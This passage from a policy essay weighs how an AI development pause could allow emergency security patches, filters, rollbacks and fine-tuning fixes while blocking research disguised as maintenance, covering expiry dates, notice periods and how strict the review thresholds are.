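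Some changes cannot wait even for a quick review. US nuclear rules allow a plant to depart from its licence in an emergency if public safety requires immediate action and the licence offers no adequate alternative. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. The FDA also lets manufacturers install most routine security patches in medical devices without asking first.

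A pause could let developers release urgent security patches, new filters and refusal training before review, provided they report each change within hours and submit the evidence within a few weeks. If reviewers found unrelated improvements in the same release, they could order the developer to remove those and keep the patch. Reviewers would rarely want to restore the old version, because that would reopen the weakness, and a developer might exploit this by putting a speed-up in every emergency patch. To discourage this, a law could withdraw the emergency route from companies that misused it.

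The rules should not include an emergency route for retraining open-weight models. Once people have downloaded new weights, nobody can take them back if a review goes badly, and retraining protects fewer people because the old weights are already public.

An expiry date would let governments correct an exemption that turned out to be too generous. The power station exclusion had no expiry date and lasted for decades. Finke considers fixed time limits for a whole agreement, followed by a conference where governments vote on whether to extend it. Such a limit is simple and easy to verify. But if developers expect the agreement to end, they can spend the last months preparing to resume, and anyone who wants to influence the vote knows when to lobby.

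If individual exemptions had expiry dates, developers would lobby for renewal, probably with their customers' support, since a lapse would stop repairs to products in use. Governments could reduce this pressure by staggering the expiry dates and giving notice. Finke recommends four months' notice before a country leaves an AI agreement, because that is about how long the fastest large data center took to build. A business that had to replace a fine-tuned model might need a similar period. Exemptions for security patches and rollbacks should probably not expire, because this work gives developers little opportunity for research.

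### How strict to be

The stricter the rule, the more harmless repairs it would delay and the less research it would let through. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes a year and 20 of them noticeably raise a model's capabilities. If officials held every change for a 30-day review, they would stop all 20 gains, assuming they made no mistakes, but they would also delay 980 harmless changes. If a quick screen sent only the 100 most suspicious changes to review and caught 15 of the 20, officials would delay just 85 harmless changes but miss five gains. Whether the quick screen is the better choice depends on how large those five gains are. A rise of two points on a school mathematics test might not matter, but an update like R1-0528 could undo much of what the pause had achieved.

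Strict rules also have drawbacks that are harder to measure. Businesses that could not get faults repaired might move to open models on their own chips, where inspectors would learn less about them. Developers might stop reporting small changes if each report led to a month's delay. Public support for the pause could also fall, since people would notice a broken chatbot much sooner than they would notice slower research.

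Accepting some leakage is easier to justify if most companies would obey a clear law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, but warns that this figure is speculative and depends on credible enforcement. A vague exemption would weaken the effect, because researchers who would never knowingly break the law might continue their research if they could honestly call it maintenance.

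If officials mistake research for upkeep and it helps AI systems do research, the effects can compound. The harm from wrongly delaying a repair does not compound, and officials can approve the repair as soon as they see the mistake. They could therefore be lenient where errors are easy to reverse or do little for AI research, as with software patches, filters, rollbacks and small customer jobs. They should be much stricter with retraining and new scaffolding that raise a model's scores on programming or machine-learning tasks, even when a customer has reported a real fault. Under this rule, the coding agent that formats one command in a hundred incorrectly would probably have to wait for its repair.
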